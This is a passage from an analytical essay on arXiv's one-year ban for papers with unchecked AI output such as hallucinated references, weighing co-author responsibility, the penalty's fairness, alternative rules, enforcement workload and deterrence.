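Official guidelines disagree too. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2017) compares four of them. The European academies' code and a statement supported by the Committee on Publication Ethics hold all authors responsible for the whole paper unless it specifies otherwise. The Council of Science Editors and the medical journal editors' committee hold each author responsible for their own part, though the medical editors also expect authors to have confidence in their colleagues' work and to help with any investigation. arXiv's wording is stricter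 than all four because authors can't limit their responsibility by stating who did what.

### The objection from specialisation

In a May 2026 article in The Conversation, Vitomir Kovanovic, who studies learning and technology at Adelaide University, made the best-known objection to banning every listed author. He accepts that each author could reasonably answer for the whole paper when people worked alone or in twos and threes. But he says many papers now have four or five authors and some have hundreds, each working on a speciality and trusting the others to do the same. If one of them includes a hallucinated reference, he writes, "banning the lot seems harsh".

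Nine years earlier, Helgesson and Eriksson had argued for the principle behind this, that a co-author should answer for misconduct only if he took part in it, encouraged it, or knew or suspected and did nothing. In their view, blame requires intention or recklessness, as it does elsewhere in life. Authors should watch for signs of trouble but needn't otherwise go through each other's work, because doing so would slow science considerably. Punishing everyone as a deterrent would treat innocent people as guilty and might scare researchers away from new collaborators. It could also affect many people, since the eight scientists with the most retractions had more than 320 co-authors on their retracted papers.

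Their argument is about fraud and only partly applies to unchecked AI output. A co-author who reads a paper may have no way to tell that its data are fabricated, whereas AI output appears in the text. arXiv penalizes the failure to check that output, and each co-author may have failed to check it. The disagreement is therefore about how much checking each co-author is responsible for.

Whether to ban every listed author should depend on the kind of evidence. A leftover chatbot comment in the main text is obvious to anyone who reads the final draft, and signing a paper should at least mean having read it. A hallucinated reference, however, looks normal until somebody searches for it. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, complained that arXiv expects every author to check every citation, including people whose time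 is worth thousands of dollars an hour. The biologist David Sanders replied in the same article that checking references is easy nowadays. Both have a point, because one person can look up 30 references in half an hour, at a minute each, but it would be a waste for eleven colleagues to repeat the search.

### Authors who never agreed

It would be absurd to hold listed authors responsible for a paper they had never heard of. In a reply to Dietterich's thread, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether arXiv would ban him if a stranger uploaded an AI-generated paper with his name on it.

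People do forge authorship. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) relays a Times Higher Education investigation into obscure journals that publish AI-generated papers under the names of prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, found one under his name. After he complained, the journal replaced his name with someone else's, and two days later with a third person's. None of these journals is connected with arXiv, but the same trick would work on any site that takes the submitter's word for who wrote a paper.

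Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that, in principle, co-authors are jointly responsible only if they consented to be listed. He said adding someone without their knowledge is itself major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the academic institutions concerned.

Establishing consent is harder. According to arXiv's help page *Authority Records*, the submitter must make sure that all co-authors have agreed. Co-authors can register as authors afterwards with a password from the submitter. Those who have registered can hardly claim they didn't know about the submission, but failing to register doesn't prove ignorance, because a co-author may not have bothered. arXiv also refuses to adjudicate authorship disputes and directs complaints to the submitter's institution, whose findings it may act on. It accepts reports of falsified authorship but warns people not to use them to reopen an ordinary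 dispute.

This leaves a problem when co-authors give different accounts. Suppose one submits a paper with invented references, and the other, who helped write it, says he never agreed to be listed. To ban him fairly, arXiv has to decide whether he is lying. It normally sends that kind of dispute elsewhere, but an institution may take months to resolve it, and an independent researcher has no institution to investigate.

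Felipe Herrera, who also replied to Dietterich, proposed that co-authors confirm their authorship. This would protect most people whose names a stranger uses without permission, and people who did agree to be listed could no longer claim they hadn't. A forger could still supply a false email address, so arXiv would need to send the request to an address it already had or could find independently.

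### A student and a supervisor

Joint responsibility works fairly well when a paper has two authors. Suppose a student pasted in the references and the supervisor approved the paper without checking them. The supervisor had enough experience to be suspicious of a strange title, the authority to ask about it, and only one co-author to supervise. Banning only the student would punish the person with less training for a check that both neglected.

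The rule may also protect junior researchers from favouritism. Minas Karamanis, commenting on the blog 4gravitons, predicted that a well-known professor would get an email and a second chance where a little-known postdoc would get a ban. If both are listed on the same paper, arXiv can't treat them so differently without openly making an exception.

The same ban hurts some authors more than others, though. A tenured professor can wait a year, while a student may need that year's papers to find a job. If the supervisor added the fake references, the student might have noticed but not dared to object. The supervisor's other students could suffer too, because Dietterich didn't specify in his posts whether a banned author may be listed on a paper that somebody else submits. If that isn't allowed, a doctoral student uninvolved in the offending paper would have to wait out the ban or leave her supervisor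 off the author list.

### Twelve authors from four fields

Suppose three oceanographers, three statisticians, three programmers and three machine-learning researchers write a paper that uses machine learning to predict ocean currents. One of the machine-learning researchers drafts the review of earlier methods and copies two references from a chatbot, both to works that don't exist. The oceanographers read the whole paper, but they don't know that literature, and the titles sound plausible.

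Sigurðsson's exceptions don't cover the twelve authors, because all of them consented and the team is far smaller than a collaboration of thousands. By default, arXiv would ban all twelve, although "typically" leaves it room to decide otherwise. The bans would total twelve years, for two references that would have brought a lone author a one-year ban.

The threat might not make such a team check more carefully. Each member has a reason to look up the references, but also a reason to hope somebody else will. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Let *c* be the burden of checking for one author, *L* the loss he expects if nobody checks, and *n* the number of authors. If they all decide separately and in the same way, the probability that nobody checks is *c*/*L* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). When the burden is a tenth of the expected loss, that probability is 1% for two authors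 and about 8% for twelve.

Real teams talk to each other, and Yin and colleagues found that rates of hallucinated references fall with team size. Joint responsibility encourages the sensible response to the ban, which is to appoint one person to check the references. But if that person skips the job, the other eleven still face a year's ban, even though they did about as much as anyone could reasonably ask, short of repeating the check themselves. Kovanovic's objection is strong here, at least for references. It would be much weaker if the paper contained a chatbot's offer to revise the abstract, because any of the twelve could have noticed that by reading the paper.

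The rule could also change who is listed as an author. *Rules for collaborative scientific writing* advises being fairly inclusive, because leaving out a colleague who expected credit does more harm than including one who contributed little. Under joint responsibility, a marginal contributor takes on the full risk of a ban for very little credit. Some will decline authorship. That is welcome where authorship was only a courtesy, but a technician who did essential measurements might reasonably decline too.

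### A collaboration of 3,000

When Dietterich announced the rule, Pierre Colmez replied that it would be "a lot of fun" in fields with endless author lists. Sigurðsson has since said that arXiv would not suspend an entire team of thousands. It would rely on the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv would then examine that member's submissions closely and might also suspend the member. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases of members bypassing internal review, and of outsiders naming a collaboration as author without telling it.

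This is better than banning 3,000 people. If each of them took half an hour to look up the same 30 references, they would spend 1,500 hours in total. A large collaboration also has committees that approve papers and can find out what went wrong, whereas twelve colleagues from different universities usually have no such committees.

However, Sigurðsson's answer covers only papers that somebody posted without permission. If a paper with a hallucinated reference passes the collaboration's internal review, the collaboration would have to decide whether to name the person who inserted the reference or the people who approved the draft, and it might be tempted to name whoever it could most easily do without.

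arXiv has also not announced where the exception begins. Papers with 50 or 300 authors, which Kovanovic had in mind when he wrote of dozens or hundreds, fall between Sigurðsson's two answers. They may have no committee to investigate, but nobody could expect every author to check every reference. Until arXiv publishes a threshold or a test, a medium-sized team can't know whether one member's carelessness would suspend everybody.

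### Narrower rules

The simplest alternative is to ban only the person who submitted the paper. arXiv already knows which account that was. But submitting is often a clerical job, and a team that knew the rule could give it to a student or to somebody about to leave research. This rule would also suit paper mills, whose customers could buy authorship without risking their own access, as long as someone else submitted the paper.

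Banning the first author would be harder to evade, since that position carries most of the credit in many fields. Hussinger and Pellens examined 184 biomedical papers from 80 US misconduct cases in which investigators had identified the culprit. First authors were 65% of those responsible and 8% of the innocent co-authors. Middle authors, who come between the second and the last, were 9% of those responsible and 55% of the innocent. The papers had 951 author positions in all and one responsible author each, so a penalty for every author would have punished about four innocent authors for each guilty one. A penalty for first authors alone would have punished about one innocent author for every two guilty ones, but would have missed about a third of the culprits.

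Hussinger and Pellens conclude that holding first authors accountable would rarely miss the person responsible, which seems optimistic given that third. *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution* also found that first and corresponding authors of Chinese medical papers were far more likely than others to take the blame. But those who took the blame may not have been guilty, and neither study is about careless references. Mathematics papers usually list authors alphabetically, so a first-author rule there would mostly punish people with surnames near the start of the alphabet.

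Damage to an author's reputation already depends partly on their role in the paper. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found that after a retraction for fraud, first authors' careers suffered most, followed by last authors' and then middle authors'. arXiv's ban is the same for every author, whatever their role.

If each paper stated who did what, arXiv could target its bans more precisely. Helgesson and Eriksson recommend agreeing on these roles before the work begins. Teams could abuse such statements by assigning the references to their most junior member or to nobody. arXiv could solve the second problem by holding everyone responsible for any part without a named owner. The first is harder to solve, because a student who depends on her supervisor can't easily refuse the job.

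Some journals instead require a guarantor, an author who accepts responsibility for the whole paper. Helgesson and Eriksson reject this for large projects because nobody has the expertise to verify everyone's research. That objection is much weaker for references, since an oceanographer who can't judge a proof in statistics can still check whether the paper it cites exists. arXiv could require the guarantor to be a senior author who regularly posts there, to stop teams from nominating someone a ban wouldn't affect.

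Helgesson and Eriksson also discuss a compromise in which every author is responsible unless the evidence shows who was at fault. For the team of twelve, the dated history of a shared draft might show who inserted the two references and who had agreed to check them, and arXiv could ban only those people. They point out that this is still unfair to authors who can't prove their innocence, and a team could persuade one member to confess falsely. The compromise would suit arXiv's cases better than fraud, because it is usually easier to trace who added a reference than who manipulated an experiment. But moderators would have to read draft histories and weigh conflicting accounts, which they don't have to do under joint responsibility.

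## Whether a year's ban is a fair penalty

A year's ban may be too much for one unchecked reference, even when a paper's sole author is clearly responsible. Dietterich justified the ban on the single ground that if authors plainly did not check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

### From one unchecked error to the whole paper

The inference depends on two premises, that readers of a preprint rely on its author to have checked it and that an author who skipped one check probably skipped others. Readers do rely on authors. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes philosophy as depending on a "good-faith agreement" in which everyone assumes that citations exist, and the same is true of arXiv's fields. But some parts of a paper require less trust than others. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without trusting its author, but nobody outside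 the laboratory can check a table of measurements that way. A fake reference should therefore reduce readers' trust in an experimental paper more than in a mathematical one.

The inference that someone who skipped one check also skipped others is weaker, but it is plausible, since a person who doesn't look up references may be just as casual about data. A made-up example shows how to use probability to judge how much a fake reference should lower a reader's confidence.

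Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten preprints in some field has a serious error in its results, and that these preprints are three times as likely as the others to contain a fake reference. Before anyone looks at the references, the odds of a serious error are 1 to 9. Finding a fake reference triples the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of one in four. That is easily high enough to justify checking the results before building on them, but the results would still be sound in three out of four such papers.

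Dietterich is right if he means that readers should stop giving a paper with unchecked errors the benefit of the doubt. Errors in the bibliography don't show that the findings are wrong, because an author may have taken great care over the experiments and treated the bibliography as a chore. A table of placeholder numbers is direct evidence against the findings, because the results in the table are invented.

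The ban is also broader than the inference behind it, because the inference is about one paper and the ban applies to everything the author writes in the following year. If nobody can trust a paper, that is a reason to decline it or take it down. In an editorial for JCOM, a science communication journal, Joubert and Riedlinger hold authors responsible for AI-generated references, but the penalty they describe applies to the manuscript, which the journal will reject, withdraw or retract.

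To justify keeping out the author's next paper as well, arXiv needs another reason, such as that he is likely to submit unchecked errors again. Sigurðsson gave one when he said the aim was to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. That is a better argument for a ban than Dietterich's, but it fits people who keep submitting junk, and the ban also applies to first-time offenders.

### Researchers who want the ban, or more

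Anna Abalkina, a Berlin researcher who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban because research has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She told Times Higher Education that the ban was aimed mainly at paper mills and not at legitimate authors, who could appeal anyway. She has also found a rise in preprints that people post partly to increase citation counts, and a reminder about good practice won't deter authors who do that.

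Her point about enforcement is good, but the rule may not catch the people she has in mind. Dietterich's standard doesn't distinguish a paper mill from a tired postdoc. The hallucinated references that Yin and colleagues found seem unlikely to come from mills, because they are spread thinly over many papers and are especially common among small and early-career teams. A mill that runs its bibliographies through a free checking tool may never trigger the rule.

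Others support the ban because they consider checking references an author's minimum duty to the reader. The physicist behind 4gravitons says you shouldn't post a paper if you don't endorse what it contains. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, has reported suspected hallucinated references in education journals. He told Grove that a fake reference means "you're just throwing in references without reading the work", and that a year's ban for that is "lenient, if anything".

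Vainker also thinks, from experience, that the reference usually means an LLM wrote much of the paper. This is otherwise hard to prove because AI detectors are unreliable. He describes these papers as polished, confident and empty, ending with a generic call for more research. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’*, he mentions one with an eight-line results section and others in which paragraphs repeat identical sentences.

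These examples are about the best support there is for Dietterich's inference, but Vainker found them by looking for bad papers, so they don't show how often a paper with one fake reference is otherwise good. Most of the suspected papers came from authors in China. When the reporter asked whether such authors might be using AI to make their English readable, Vainker conceded that this was plausible in about a third of cases.

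He argues that stronger penalties are needed now because many authors no longer fear getting caught. Retraction worked as a punishment, he says, "when everyone in the field knew each other and reputations really mattered". Achal Agrawal, who founded the nonprofit India Research Watch, calls punishments short-term and unsustainable, but says they are necessary as long as institutions reward quantity, "even when sometimes they might be unfair". His group lobbied for a new rule at India's main research funder that will require grant applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years.

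### A speeding ticket

The best-known critic of the ban is Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College. He compares a hallucinated reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit, which he says deserves a ticket, not the death penalty. He agrees that people should think less of an author who includes such a reference, but denies that it makes the author a failed or deceptive scholar.

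Some of the arguments on his side are weak. arXiv isn't banning anyone for wrong page numbers, but Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, objects that good researchers shouldn't waste their talent on getting them right. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Miller asking what an author should do about a citation in a language he can't read. Pasting the title into a search engine is usually enough to find out whether the work exists.

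Miller has a better argument. Since a stroke took away some of the use of his dominant hand, he can imagine pressing "delete" on a bad citation without the keyboard registering it. An author who did that would have checked the reference and, by the letter of Dietterich's standard, done nothing wrong, but the submitted file would look the same as one nobody had checked. Judging neglect from the finished paper will sometimes mean punishing a slip as neglect, and this matters more when the penalty is heavier.

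Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, considers leftover chatbot comments less serious than false citations. Papers are long, he says, and even a good one could have a bad copy and paste somewhere in the supplementary material. He calls a permanent penalty for a single piece of sloppiness "absurd".

"Permanent" refers to the requirement that later papers pass peer review first. Sigurðsson has since told CERN Courier that this requirement applies only in some cases and typically ends after three papers, which greatly weakens the charge of a lifetime ban. A first offence still carries a year's exclusion, and it's not obvious why a stray sentence in an appendix should carry the same penalty as a table of invented data.

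The same one-year ban also hurts a doctoral student more than a professor. A professor has readers who will look for her work elsewhere, and she probably has papers under review that will satisfy the peer-review condition. Early-career researchers are likely to receive more of the bans because they are likely to break the rule more often, which isn't unfair in itself. But arXiv chose a penalty that also makes each ban harsher for them, and they have had the least chance to learn the customs of their field.

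Minas Karamanis, in the comments on 4gravitons, also worries about innocent people. He says AI detectors often flag people who write English as a second language or in a formal style, and junior researchers without institutional backing are the least able to contest an accusation. The blog's author answered that arXiv is not policing style, and that nobody is likely to break this rule without pasting text straight from an LLM. That seems right for hallucinated references and leftover comments. Karamanis replied that many people he knows write their papers directly in Claude Code, an AI coding tool, without pasting anything. If so, who gets banned will depend more and more on how well people supervise a tool that edits the paper itself.

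Nobody knows how many researchers take either side. Wilkins, whose article makes fun of the objectors, calls them a "vocal minority", but he didn't count anyone, and there seems to be no published poll of arXiv's authors. Most of the recorded opinion comes from X, where people called Miller a "fraud" and a "pathetic loser", and one of them promised to complain to his employer. Among the objectors, the biotech founder Neal Amin wrote that "this is what overreaction looks like and how gatekeeping starts". Joy Buchanan of Economist Writing Every Day caused unease by mentioning the peer-review condition, which suggests that people were judging quite different penalties, depending on how much of the thread they had read.

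### Worse faults without a fixed ban

Vitomir Kovanovic supports some sanction for reckless use of AI, but finds arXiv's ban drastic and inconsistent with how other faults are treated. In the article that ScienceAlert republished, he points out that nobody gets a ban for pushing a discredited theory, relying on poor evidence or arguing illogically, any of which can do more damage than a bad bibliography entry.

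arXiv does have some answer to this. It can decline papers that fall below scholarly standards, and it can suspend people who misrepresent their work, so the difference is between a fixed penalty and a discretionary one. There is also a good reason not to fix a penalty for fringe theories. Somebody would have to decide which theories are hopeless, and the whole use of a preprint server is that people can post ideas that may turn out to be wrong. Whether a cited article exists is a question of fact that two people with opposite views of the theory can settle in the same way.

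Hallucinated references are easier to punish than some other faults, but they aren't necessarily worse. Someone who forgets to replace an LLM's placeholder numbers is banned for a year, while someone who invents measurements by hand and formats the table neatly may never face a penalty.

Miller applies the same reasoning to citations. As a student he spent days checking references for the Stanford Law Review, and he considers it "much worse" to cite a real work for something it doesn't say than to cite a work that doesn't exist. He argues that hallucinated references are so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature.

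He is probably right that misused references are worse than hallucinated ones, because a reader who looks up a hallucinated reference finds nothing and becomes suspicious, while a reader who looks up a misused one finds a real paper and may stop there. But he is probably wrong about the reason, since a hallucinated reference isn't obvious to a reader who doesn't look it up. Most hallucinated references survive peer review, and nonexistent papers have collected dozens of citations from authors who presumably never tried to find them.

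David Sanders, the Purdue biologist, is concerned with the carelessness that a fake reference reveals. He calls hallucinated references an "easy screening mechanism" for badly written and edited articles, and asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they can't be bothered to check their references. He would retract papers with such references even when the error was unintentional and the main conclusions stand, because readers' trust in the article is "irreparably undermined". He doesn't really dispute Miller's ranking, which is based on the harm a fake reference does, so both can be right.

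Sanders's argument has a limit, though, because doctors examine patients who screen positive before deciding whether to operate. If a fake reference is mainly a warning about the rest of the paper, the natural response is to check the rest. arXiv has no reviewers to do that, and it imposes the ban on the basis of the warning alone. Sanders himself says hallucinated references may amount to misconduct if they are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness".

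The gap that Miller complains of may also widen. Tay found that academic search tools such as Elicit and Undermind almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Their remaining errors are mostly small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. As authors move to these tools, invented references, which bring a ban, will become rarer, while the fault that Miller considers worse will still carry no fixed penalty.

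### Letting software check the references

Kovanovic would rather use AI to catch the errors than punish people for them. He writes that current systems can check whether every entry in a reference list is a real paper, and a person then examines the suspicious ones. AI can also run quick checks on things like a paper's statistics.

Publishers have begun to do this. The British Educational Research Association told Grove that Wiley, which runs its submission platform, automatically screens manuscripts for referencing errors and alerts the editors, who may reject the paper or ask the author for corrections, depending on how bad the errors are. Springer Nature has been more hesitant. Its research integrity director, Chris Graf, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the job is harder than it looks, partly because simple tools raise false alarms.

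How practical it would be for arXiv to check those alarms depends largely on who does it. At 30 references per paper, September's 40,363 submissions contained about 1.2 million references. A checker that wrongly flagged 3.7% of them, the rate of the best system described earlier, would produce about 45,000 false alarms a month. At five minutes each, checking them would take 3,750 hours, or twelve and a half hours a month for each of arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators. If arXiv instead showed the flags to authors before they submitted, there would be about one false alarm per paper, which an author could check quickly because he should have the paper he cited. Kovanovic's proposal therefore looks quite sensible as a step in the submission form, though impractical as a job for moderators.

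The blog 4gravitons suggests going further and making hallucinated references nearly impossible. Most arXiv authors write in LaTeX, a document language similar to computer code, and particle physicists already copy their citations from INSPIRE, a database that updates itself from arXiv. Every citation could link to a database record and produce an error message if the record didn't exist, with exceptions for unpublished work. The physicist Sylvain Ribault replied that few Wikipedia editors use a similar system there, Cite Q, because typing a reference as plain text is easier. Authors would probably have to be compelled to use such a tool.

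Neither proposal would catch leftover comments or placeholder tables. A more serious objection from supporters of the ban is that, if Sanders is right that fake references are useful as a symptom, removing them before submission also hides the carelessness behind them. Someone submitting an empty, machine-written paper would delete the two bad references the software listed and post the rest. The paper would be better for readers who follow citations, but moderators would find it harder to recognize as worthless.

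### Warnings, corrections and second offences

A warning is the mildest penalty that would still leave a record. It is especially appealing here because arXiv announced the ban in a post on X, and an author who reads only its official policies won't find it. arXiv's general enforcement rules also base penalties partly on severity and repeated violations, but Dietterich's ban lasts a year regardless of either. The drawback of a warning is that everyone can break the rule once without being banned, and someone who posts junk deliberately will do so.

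If arXiv returns the paper for correction, an honest author loses a few days and readers get a better paper, which a ban alone doesn't give them. But somebody has to check the corrected version, and an author who asks the same chatbot for replacement references may send back new fake ones. Returning the paper works best when it has one or two bad references but otherwise looks sound. It works badly when the paper is mostly machine output, because the author would fix only the errors someone had noticed.

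A ban for a second offence would separate unlucky authors from careless ones more reliably. Similarly, two US lawyers lost the right to practise in a major appeals court for six months after repeatedly filing briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Their suspension was half as long as arXiv's ban, but losing the right to appear in court hurts a lawyer more than being barred from submitting to arXiv hurts most researchers.

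Suppose a careful author has a 1% chance of leaving a hallucinated reference in any one paper, a careless author has a 20% chance, and each writes ten papers. The chance that each eventually faces a ban depends on the rule and on how many of the errors arXiv notices:

| Errors noticed | Ban comes after | Careful author banned | Careless author banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First offence | 10% | 89% |
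| All | Second offence | 0.4% | 62% |
| One in five | First offence | 2% | 34% |
| One in five | Second offence | 0.02% | 6% |

If arXiv noticed every error, waiting for a second offence would clearly be fairer, because it would spare nearly all the careful authors and still catch most of the careless ones. If arXiv notices only one error in five, a second-offence rule catches hardly anybody. A careless author's first detected offence would also seldom be his first, because on average arXiv would have missed four before it. This supports acting on the first detected offence, though neither Dietterich nor Sigurðsson has made the argument publicly. The argument is weaker for a student submitting her first paper, because she has no earlier papers in which arXiv could have missed errors.

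Sholto David, known for finding manipulated images in biomedical papers, thinks universities should do most of the punishing, as other employers do. He worries that tough sanctions may punish people unfairly, "especially students". He still calls arXiv's policy reasonable at first glance, because people with long records of manipulating data currently keep publishing.

arXiv could meet much of the criticism by matching the penalty to the evidence. An invented results table, or a bibliography with several invented works, leaves little room for an honest slip and could bring the year's ban at once. One fake reference or a stray chatbot comment could bring a recorded warning and a return for correction, with a ban the next time. Moderators would have to decide which group a paper belonged to, and would hear from authors who disagreed. Buchanan, who has written about content moderation before,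 observes that a free platform can't easily offer good customer service, and a fixed year for everyone needs much less of it.

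## Whether the ban can be enforced and deter

Because the penalty is fixed, arXiv doesn't have to argue over the length of each ban, but someone still has to decide who gets one. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University likes the aim of the ban but doubts that it will work. He told Times Higher Education that banning everyone who breaks the rule would mean judging thousands of papers a year and answering the appeals, which he expects to be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursues only a small fraction of them. arXiv could reduce the work by enforcing the rule selectively, but an author who will probably escape punishment even when caught has little reason to start checking references.

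### The work of full enforcement

Yin and colleagues estimated that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 hallucinated references. The number of cases this implies depends on how many fake references each affected paper contains. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 affected papers, an average of 1.4, and *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 in 14, an average of 2.1. At two per paper, arXiv would have had about 1,680 cases that month, or about 20,000 a year at that rate. Rejected submissions would add more, since the rule covers them too.

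The time per case has to be a guess. *Testing Our Foundations* had to check 464 suspect references to find the 14 papers, or about 33 per paper. Suppose checking each suspect takes five minutes. Once a moderator finds a fake, suppose recording the evidence takes him 15 minutes, confirming it takes the section chair 10, and writing to the author takes another five. Suppose also that one author in five appeals and that each appeal takes an hour.

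| Task | Time per offending paper | Hours a month for 1,680 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fake references | 2 hours 45 minutes | 4,620 |
| Confirming them and telling the author | 30 minutes | 840 |
| Appeals | 12 minutes on average | 336 |
| Total | 3 hours 27 minutes | 5,796 |

That would take about 36 people working full time, or 19 hours a month from each of arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators. On these assumptions, finding cases takes almost four times as long as judging them and handling appeals, the work Richardson stressed. Better software could greatly reduce the time spent finding cases, and readers who file complaints find them for free.

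Judging alone would take each moderator an average of about four hours a month, but some would have far more work than others. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted the papers arXiv received in September 2026 and found that half had a computer science listing. If half of the cases did too, the chair of that section would spend 140 hours a month confirming evidence, which is nearly a full-time job for a volunteer. The cases would also add almost a fifth to the nearly 9,000 support tickets that Boboris reports for the same month.

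arXiv therefore seems unable to enforce the ban fully for now. It will have to act on the cases that moderators notice or readers report, so whether the ban deters anyone depends on how authors respond to a small risk of being caught.

### What an author risks by not checking

A small risk can still change behaviour if the penalty is heavy enough. Suppose an author does not check his reference list. Let *p* be the chance that arXiv catches a fake reference in his paper, *q* the chance that it then bans him, and *C* the hours of work he would give up to avoid a ban. His expected loss from skipping the check is *p* × *q* × *C* hours. If he cares only about his own time, he will check the list when that loss is greater than the time checking takes. At a minute per reference, an average list of 30 takes half an hour.

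Suppose that one unchecked chatbot bibliography in five contains a fake reference and that arXiv notices one such paper in 20, which makes *p* 1%. If it bans half of the authors it catches, the chance of a ban is 0.5% per unchecked paper. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the ban's deterrent effect depends on what the author has to lose.

| Author | Cost of a ban | Average cost of not checking | Chance of a ban above which checking pays |
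|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher | 200 hours | 1 hour | 0.25% |
| Paper mill that can get a new name easily | 2 hours | 36 seconds | 25% |
| Paper mill that needs an endorser for each new name | 20 hours | 6 minutes | 2.5% |

A one-in-400 chance of a ban is enough to make the researcher check. Richardson's worry concerns *q*, but on these figures arXiv could let off almost three-quarters of the researchers it caught and checking would still be worth their while. His argument is therefore weaker than it looks for people whose careers depend on arXiv, but it is strong for the paper mill, which would check only if it expected a ban for at least one in four unchecked papers. Anna Abalkina thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, but it may deter them least.

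The January endorsement rule helps more here than the ban does, because it makes a name harder to replace. Some mills also can't use invented names, because a customer who buys authorship wants his own name on the paper. The ban would fall on him, but the mill would keep his money and find another customer. Invented names are more useful to someone who posts papers only to cite his own work, since a citation counts no matter who makes it.

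Better models weaken even honest researchers' incentive to check. If only one chatbot bibliography in 50 contained a fake, and nothing else changed, the average loss from not checking would drop from an hour to six minutes. Someone who cared only about the ban would then rationally skip the check. There would be far fewer fakes, but those that remained would be more likely to get through.

All this assumes that authors know the rule and roughly know the odds. Yin and colleagues found that authors who cite nonexistent works are much more likely than others to have published nothing before 2023. A newcomer who has never heard of a penalty announced on X will not be deterred by it, however large *C* is. Others check for reasons unrelated to arXiv, such as to avoid looking foolish in front of colleagues.

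### Careless authors and bulk submitters

The ban and the submission cap work against different offenders. Most hallucinated references seem to come from careless authors with one or two in a paper. The cap doesn't affect someone who posts one careless paper a year, but the threat of a ban might persuade him to spend half an hour checking his bibliography. Someone who submits ten thin papers a month with accurate references doesn't break Dietterich's rule, but the cap stops eight of those papers without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

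The ban does reach careless bulk submitters, because they take the risk so often. With a 0.5% chance of a ban per unchecked paper, an author who posts two a year has a 1% chance of being banned that year, while one who posts 120 has a 45% chance. The cap would limit the bulk submitter to 24 papers a year, which would lower the chance of a ban to 11% but also remove most of the reason for wanting one.

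A ban can also save moderators work without deterring anybody, because a banned author cannot submit. Proving a case against someone who posts 24 papers a year takes about as long as proving one against someone who posts two, but the ban spares moderators 12 times as many papers. If arXiv enforces the rule selectively, it would therefore save the most time by starting with frequent submitters. Occasional authors, who probably account for many of the fake references, would then have even less reason to check their papers.

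The cap's potential effect depends on whether prolific authors are behind the rise in submissions. Contaldi examined this in mathematics, the field where submissions have recently grown most. He had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, collect the data, run the analysis and write the first draft under his direction. Mathematics submissions, excluding those also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, and the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536. On a logarithmic scale, the additional authors account for 67% of the growth in submissions, higher output per author for 18%, and smaller teams for 15%.

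Very prolific mathematicians have become more common, though. Contaldi found 53 names that each appeared on more than five papers in September 2026, up from three a year earlier, and the highest number of papers under one name rose from six to twelve. The increase is partly due to the larger sample, in which different people who share a name are more often counted as one.

In September 2026, 23.5% of the mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month. Contaldi treats this as the largest share that the cap could have affected. The real share must be smaller, because an author with three papers loses only one, and a co-author can often submit it instead. Contaldi counted papers and did not assess their quality, so the count doesn't refute Dietterich's complaint about a small proportion of authors.

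He also found that single-author papers increased by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while papers with several authors increased by 33% and 13%. Yin and colleagues had found the highest rates of hallucinated references among single authors and small teams. A single-author paper makes it clear whom to ban, but if that pattern still holds, more of arXiv's papers now come from the people most likely to break the rule, with no co-author to notice the errors.

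### Tools that soon stop working

Enforcement also depends on tools that may not last. Sigurðsson warned in CERN Courier that they have a "short useful lifetime" because AI models keep changing and users react to what arXiv does.

Software that looks for LLM-like prose may miss text from models newer than those it was trained on, and an author who learns that a paper will be flagged for its style can have another model rephrase it. Contaldi used no detectors in his study, partly for this reason. He expects them to be least reliable when an AI agent has done the analysis as well as the writing, because much of its contribution is then in the code and results.

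Reference checkers should stay accurate for longer than prose detectors, since whether a paper exists doesn't depend on which model cited it. But authors can use them too. Suppose arXiv adopts a public checker that catches 90 of every 100 fake references. If every author runs it before submitting and deletes what it finds, arXiv will catch none of the remaining ten, but 90% of the fakes will be gone, which is most of what the ban is supposed to achieve. Rephrasing a paper to evade a prose detector, by contrast, doesn't improve its content.

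Later tools could also catch authors who evade detection at first. arXiv papers stay online, and arXiv has announced no deadline for complaints, so a checker installed in 2028 could examine papers from 2026. If a fake reference has a 1% chance of being noticed each year, it has nearly a 10% chance of being noticed within ten years. If arXiv is willing to punish old mistakes, this added risk would make the ban a stronger deterrent than the risk of being caught in the first week alone.

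### Results since May 2026

arXiv has published no figures on how many authors it has banned since the announcement, how many have appealed, or how many appeals have succeeded. Sigurðsson gave none in July when he described the procedure to CERN Courier. No disputed ban seems to have become public by early December 2026. There may have been very few bans, but someone banned for not reading his own paper also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

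Nobody appears to have measured whether hallucinated references on arXiv have declined since May. The number of submissions is a poor substitute, because an author who now checks references still submits a paper. Times Higher Education reported 42,152 submissions for October, 52% more than the 27,692 that Contaldi gives for October 2025.

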